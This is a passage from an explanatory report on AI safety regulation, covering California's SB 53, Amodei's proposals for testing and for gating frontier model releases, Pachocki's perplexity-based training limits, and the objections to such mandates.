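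California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their voluntary promises enforceable. Developers can still revise their frameworks, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. A company may therefore keep its more ambitious commitments in a document that the law doesn't enforce.

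A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. In California, a single $1 million fine would be far too small to close the $6 million gap in the example, but it may be adequate for reporting duties, which cost much less.

The bill that the New York legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation.

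California also has narrower AI laws. One requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Another requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The chatbot law is closer to prescribing a safeguard, but it applies to one kind of product and one kind of harm.

Before SB 53 passed, a policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", and Anthropic replied that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did (Albergotti, 2025, *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). Both could be right. A law that formalises existing practice adds little at first, but it makes the practice harder to abandon. Amodei had made the same case for a federal disclosure law in June 2025, arguing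 that companies might become less willing to publish as their models grew more powerful (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department also used an older power, export controls, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government can therefore act quickly without a new law, but developers had no published safety standard they could have used to predict this decision.

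### Proposals for stronger rules

Amodei's position has changed as models have improved. In 2023 and 2024, he considered detailed safety rules premature because nobody knew which risks would appear or how to test for them. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to treat frontier models more like aircraft by requiring outside testing and having the power to block a release.

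The proposals in Amodei's November essay go further still. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
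3. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth principles would go beyond disclosure, because a developer could report everything honestly and still not get permission. The proposed waiting period is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. However, Amodei gives no figures for the capability thresholds, which would largely determine how strict the law was.

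thezvi welcomes the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement in a way that a reluctant company couldn't game. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, and a voluntary evaluator has no such power. Under Amodei's full proposal, a regulator would have it.

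Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post whose author works at OpenAI, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to policies that ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. Its author would still support laws that keep people in control of AI development. The waiting period is harder to defend solely as a way to keep people in control, because it would also stop researchers from using a new model under close supervision.

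Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different kind of threshold on 22 November. Developers would agree not to train models beyond certain limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor them. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores on OpenAI's main internal test, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 would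 be equivalent to a choice between two.

Such a limit would be easier to check than a general promise to be careful, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

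OpenAI's test uses the company's private code, and Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. His proposal doesn't specify an initial limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify the results. Because it calls for a voluntary agreement to restrict development, it would also face the antitrust problem.

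### Objections to mandates

Mandates can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Tests costing $10 million would take a quarter of the small developer's original $40 million budget in the earlier example, but only 2 per cent of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. Exempting small developers removes most of this burden, and the government could reduce the jump in costs at the threshold by phasing in the duties or doing some of the testing itself, as CAISI did when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

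Anthropic plans to put substantial money behind its legislative proposal, which lends some support to the suspicion that established companies will write the rules to suit themselves. The danger is greater with some rules, such as complicated paperwork requirements, which are hardest on companies with few lawyers. A capability threshold may instead be hardest on the leader, which reaches it first and has to stop while its rivals catch up. Lawmakers could let the regulator assign testers to companies, so that testers don't depend on developers for their next contract.

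A law may also require a particular method before anyone knows whether it is the right one, as the 1979 scrubber rule did. Amodei's proposal would leave the thresholds to an expert agency, which could change them faster than Congress could pass a new law. But an agency that can easily change rules can also use that power to favour or punish particular companies. In his June essay, Amodei therefore asks for safeguards against political favouritism and proposes limiting the power to block models to four kinds of risk. Such limits make the law less flexible, but they also reduce the risk of abuse.

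David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation must ruin an industry, but it leaves open how much a particular rule would slow AI development.

Strict rules could also push development abroad or towards open models. The EU limits this by applying its rules to every model sold there, including open models that pose systemic risk. It still has little control over downloaded weights or foreign companies' internal models.

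Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres. A 90-day delay could still use up a quarter to a half of an American lead of six to twelve months. Repeated delays could use up the rest if Chinese developers didn't wait too. The actual loss should be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with older models during each delay.

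Other duties would reduce the lead much less. Testing can run alongside much of a developer's other work, and better security for model weights would help preserve the lead.
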